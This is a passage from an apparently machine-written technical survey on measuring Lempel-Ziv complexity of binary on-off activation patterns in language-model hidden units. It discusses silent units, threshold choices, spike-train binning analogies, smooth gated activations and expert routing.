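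#### Units that never switch on

With 30 of 5,632 units active per token, the average unit is active on about 0.5 per cent of tokens. If every unit were equally active and switched on at random, about a quarter of them would stay inactive throughout a text of 256 tokens. Some units are much more active than others, so the inactive share is probably larger.

Each silent unit adds a constant row to the table, which lowers multichannel LZ just as unresponsive sources lower PCI. Two networks whose active units behave identically could therefore have different uncorrected scores if one has more silent units.

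Correcting for the share of ones fails for silent units, though it is otherwise sensible. Their source entropy is zero, so the entropy correction divides by zero. Using a shuffled copy as the reference gives them a score of 1, the value for a perfectly random string, because the copy is the same string of zeros. A unit that is active only once has nearly the same problem, since its string usually has three or four words wherever the 1 falls. When averaging single-unit scores, it is therefore best to set a minimum number of ones and report how many units fall below it.

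### What the zero cut discards

The zero cut records when a unit is active but not how strongly. Zhu and colleagues give a formula for the most information that a sparse activation can contain. If p is the share of active values and the computer stores each number in d bits, the maximum per value is

H(p) + p × (d − 1).

The first term is the on-off part and the second is the size of the active values. The second term leaves out the sign bit because active values are always positive. For Nemotron-H with 16-bit numbers, the two terms are 0.38 and 1.09 bits, so the on-off string contains about a quarter of the maximum information. Its true share is probably higher, because the formula assumes that an active unit is equally likely to output any positive number the format allows.

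*On-Off Pattern Encoding and Path-Count Encoding as Deep Neural Network Representations* (2024) describes a direct test of how much a trained network itself depends on the sizes of its activations. A researcher could run this test before relying on a threshold of zero, by replacing the activations with their on-off symbols and examining how the network responds.

A third symbol can preserve some information about the size of activations. Suppose one unit outputs 2, 2, 0, 2, 2, 0 and another outputs 0.1, 2, 0, 2, 0.1, 0. Thresholding at zero gives 110110 for both. With three symbols, where 0 means silent, 1 weakly active and 2 strongly active, the strings are 220220 and 120210.

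The benefit of a third symbol depends on sparsity. Splitting a unit's active values into weak and strong at their median adds at most one bit per active step. For a unit active on half of steps, this raises the maximum entropy from 1 to 1.5 bits per symbol. For a unit active on 5 per cent of steps, the maximum rises only from 0.29 to 0.34 bits. A third symbol is therefore most useful in layers with many active units, or when two conditions are likely to differ in the strength of activity rather than its timing.

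Another option is to cut each unit's pre-activation at its median. This removes the influence of sparsity, and even a silent unit yields a varied string. But that string can reflect variation that has no effect on the network. If a unit's pre-activation alternates between −3 and −1, the median cut gives 0101..., while the unit outputs only zeros. The median cut therefore makes sense for studying a unit's input rather than its output, which the zero cut describes.

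### Spike trains

Spike trains from real neurons, like sparse ReLU activations, are empty at most time steps. A neuron's spikes are practically identical, unlike nonzero ReLU activations, so a binary string loses no information about spike size. It can still lose information about the timing and number of spikes, depending on how wide the researcher makes the time bins.

Amigó and colleagues recorded spikes to a precision of 10 microseconds in the cortex of anaesthetised cats and in slices of ferret brain. They wrote 1 for every bin with a spike and varied only the bin width. The table shows their LZ estimates of the entropy rate for two neurons in brain slices. They stimulated both neurons with random currents, which changed slowly for neuron A and quickly for neuron B.

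| Bin width | A, bits per second | A, bits per symbol | B, bits per second | B, bits per symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 53.4 | 0.53 | 19.0 | 0.19 |
| 5 ms | 67.2 | 0.34 | 24.4 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 ms | 74.7 | 0.25 | 26.0 | 0.09 |

Narrower bins raise the entropy per second because they record the timing of spikes more precisely. They lower the entropy per symbol, which is the usual normalized LZ, because more of the bins are empty. The same spike train can therefore seem more or less complex depending on the unit.

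The bin width also changed the difference between responses. For two spike trains from the cats, one estimate was 31 per cent higher than the other with 10-millisecond bins but only 8 per cent higher with 3.3-millisecond bins.

For neuron A, the LZ estimates were within 5 per cent of those from the standard method based on word frequencies. For neuron B, they were 12 to 16 per cent lower, which Amigó and colleagues tentatively attribute to a lack of stationarity. The same problem could arise in language models, because their activity varies strongly along a text.

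An artificial network already works in discrete steps, so it needs no time bins. But a researcher who merges steps, for example to combine the tokens of a word, is binning the signal again. Suppose a unit is active on a random 5 per cent of tokens, which gives 0.29 bits per symbol. If tokens are merged in pairs, with a 1 when the unit is active on either, almost 10 per cent of the symbols are ones. The entropy rises to 0.46 bits per symbol but falls to 0.23 bits per token.

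### Smooth activation functions

Most current open language models have no exact zeros to count. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested feed-forward layers that multiply two values, a gate g, which first passes through a nonlinear function, and a second value u. Some of these gated versions worked better than plain ReLU. *Prox* (2026) describes one of them, SwiGLU, as still the most widely adopted, with Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. Its output is

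u × SiLU(g), where SiLU(g) = g/(1 + e⁻ᵍ).

Raschka also lists DeepSeek and GPT-OSS among the models that use SiLU. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese laboratory Moonshot released in July 2026, uses a different smooth function called SiTU, according to its model card. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) gives the formula as

4 tanh(g/4) σ(g) × 25 tanh(u/25),

where σ is the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). The result is zero only if g or u is exactly zero.

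We can still apply a zero cut to such outputs, but it no longer separates active units from silent ones:

| g | u | Output of SwiGLU | Zero cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | 1 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | 0 |
| −8 | −2 | 0.005 | 1 |

The second output is large but gets a 0, while the third is negligible but gets a 1. Thresholding the gate g at zero instead would correctly mark the first two as active. But SiLU(−1) is −0.27, so a 0 would not always mean an output of zero, and the on-off pattern would no longer determine a linear function. The models of Cetin and colleagues use ReLU for the gate, so they produce exact zeros. Since u can be negative, their outputs should count as active whenever they are nonzero, not only when they are positive.

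Smooth activation functions need a threshold on absolute size. At each token, Szatkowski and colleagues keep just enough of the largest activations to make up a chosen fraction of the total absolute size, and set the rest to zero. They find the highest share of zeros at which a model retains at least 99 per cent of its performance. For LLaDA-8B, a language model that refines a whole text in several passes, this share averaged 57 or 68 per cent, depending on which activations they set to zero, and it varied considerably between tasks.

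This threshold has a practical justification, but it makes each unit's symbol depend on the other units. Suppose five activations are 6, −3, 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, and the chosen fraction is 90 per cent. The first two become 1s. If only the first activation changes, rising to 60, it alone becomes a 1, so the second unit's symbol changes although its activation did not. A separate threshold for each unit avoids this.

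Some open models still use ReLU variants. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports squared ReLU in a model whose feed-forward layers are split into smaller networks called experts. Six of 128 experts process each token, alongside two shared experts that process every token. A unit in one of the 128 experts can therefore be inactive because the model did not select its expert, as well as because ReLU set its output to zero. On average, the expert is not selected for 95 per cent of tokens. If a researcher writes zeros for those tokens, the string mostly shows when the model selects the expert. Omitting them gives a string that describes the unit itself, but neighbouring symbols can come from tokens far apart in the text.

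### Has anyone measured the LZ of on-off patterns?

A search of arXiv found no study that computes LZ on the on-off patterns of hidden units. The closest match, *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations* (2020), defines the complexity of a ReLU layer as the entropy of its on-off patterns across a data set. This is the same calculation as amplitude coalition entropy in EEG before scaling. This entropy ignores the order of the patterns, which suits image classifiers, but its sampling problem is far worse in a layer with thousands of units than with 25 electrodes.

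Other researchers have applied LZ to the function a network computes. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) and *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) use variants of LZ76 on the string of a network's binary outputs for every possible input. *Neural Redshift* (2024) compresses a network's outputs over a grid of inputs and finds that the order in which the algorithm reads the grid makes very little difference. These strings describe the network's outputs, and two networks with the same outputs can have quite different hidden activity.

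*On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* comes closer to analyzing a sequence of hidden patterns. It moves the input gradually along a path and counts the distinct on-off patterns. The LZ complexity of the same sequence would also depend on their order.
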